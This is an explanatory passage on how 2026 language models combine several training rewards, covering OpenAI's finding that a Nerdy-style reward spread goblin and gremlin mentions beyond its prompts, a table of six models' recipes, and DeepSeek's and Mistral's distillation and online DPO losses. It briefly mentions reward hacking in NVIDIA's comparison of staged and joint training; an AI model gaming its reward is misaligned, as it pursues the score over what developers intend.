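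OpenAI compared training responses that mentioned goblins or gremlins with responses to the same tasks that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward for the Nerdy style was higher for the responses with these words. OpenAI applied this reward only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality, but during training the words also became more common without that prompt, by nearly the same proportion.

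Reusing the model's own responses in training may have helped the habit spread. OpenAI found many examples with these words in GPT-5.5's supervised fine-tuning data, and notes that preference data can also carry such habits. A developer who switches to DPO could therefore inherit the effects of an earlier explicit reward through the training pairs.

### Recipes from 2026

Developers still combine many rewards, but they often assign them to different prompts, training stages or models. The table compares six models from 2026, based on reports published that year: Mistral's *Ministral 3*, JetBrains' *Mellum2 Technical Report*, *DeepSeek-V4*, and NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super*, *Nemotron 3 Ultra* and *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*. Distillation here means training one model to match the token probabilities of several specialist models, called teachers.

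| Model | Rewards | How the developer combines them | Direct preference stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 Reasoning | Reasoning tasks, then lists of criteria checked by a language model | Share of criteria met | Online DPO, last |
| Nemotron 3 Super | Verifiable rewards, then human preferences | Separate stages | None reported |
| Mellum 2 | Programmatic checks | One mix of tasks for each version of the model | None reported |
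| DeepSeek-V4 | Rules, tests and a model that judges by written criteria | Separate specialists, then distillation | None reported |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Verifiable rewards, including for safety and chat | One joint stage, then teachers and distillation | None reported |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super | Verifiers and reward models | A suitable scorer for each prompt, then teachers and distillation | None reported |

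JetBrains comes closest to Lou and colleagues' concern. It avoided RLHF so that noise from a learned reward model could not dominate the gradient. But this argument applies as much to a single reward model as to several, and JetBrains gives it as a reason for its design rather than reporting a failed run. JetBrains could do without a reward model because a program can check the answer to every prompt in its training data, which is rarely possible for helpfulness and harmlessness.

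NVIDIA and DeepSeek disagree about training on many tasks at once. In *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), NVIDIA found that training on all tasks simultaneously was more stable and less prone to reward hacking than its earlier method of training on them in stages. DeepSeek, by contrast, replaced its mixed reinforcement learning stage entirely, because it considers mixed training and parameter averaging likely to reduce performance. For DeepSeek-V4, it trained more than ten specialists with GRPO and combined them by minimising

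$$\sum_i w_i\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_i)$$

where $\pi_i$ is a specialist and $w_i$ its weight. If the weights sum to 1 and every specialist contributes on a prompt, the ideal result follows the product rule that Shi, Chen and colleagues used to combine policies during generation. DeepSeek, however, intends the student to learn mainly from the specialist for the task at hand, such as the coding model on a coding problem. That avoids conflicts between tasks, but it cannot settle a conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness within one answer.

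Distillation can also be unstable. DeepSeek notes that estimating the KL divergence from the sampled token alone, the usual shortcut, gives noisy gradients and often destabilises training. This noise comes from the estimate rather than from a reward model. DeepSeek therefore compares the probabilities of all possible next tokens.

NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super had a separate final stage for human preferences, whereas Nemotron 3.5 Super trains on verifiable and preference rewards together before learning from specialist teachers. NVIDIA also reduced a mismatch between the software that generates responses and the software that trains on them. The two can assign different probabilities to the same text, which distorts the probability ratios in GRPO regardless of the rewards. So much changed between versions that nobody can tell from the finished models how much the joint training contributed.

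Mistral keeps direct preference training as the last stage but relies on an explicit reward model to judge the pairs. As in MO-ODPO, the current policy writes both responses, but the loss replaces the fixed winner with the reward model's estimated probability $p$ that the first is better:

$$-p\log\sigma(\beta\Delta) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference between the two responses' log ratios. The loss is lowest when $\sigma(\beta\Delta) = p$. A 60% preference therefore aims for a difference of 0.41 in implicit reward and a 95% preference for 2.94, whereas a fixed label sets no such limit.

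Mistral also calibrates the reward model's probabilities and rescales the loss to make training more stable. A response stuck in an endless loop automatically counts as the loser. Mistral found that this online version of DPO matched human preferences significantly better than DPO on a fixed dataset.
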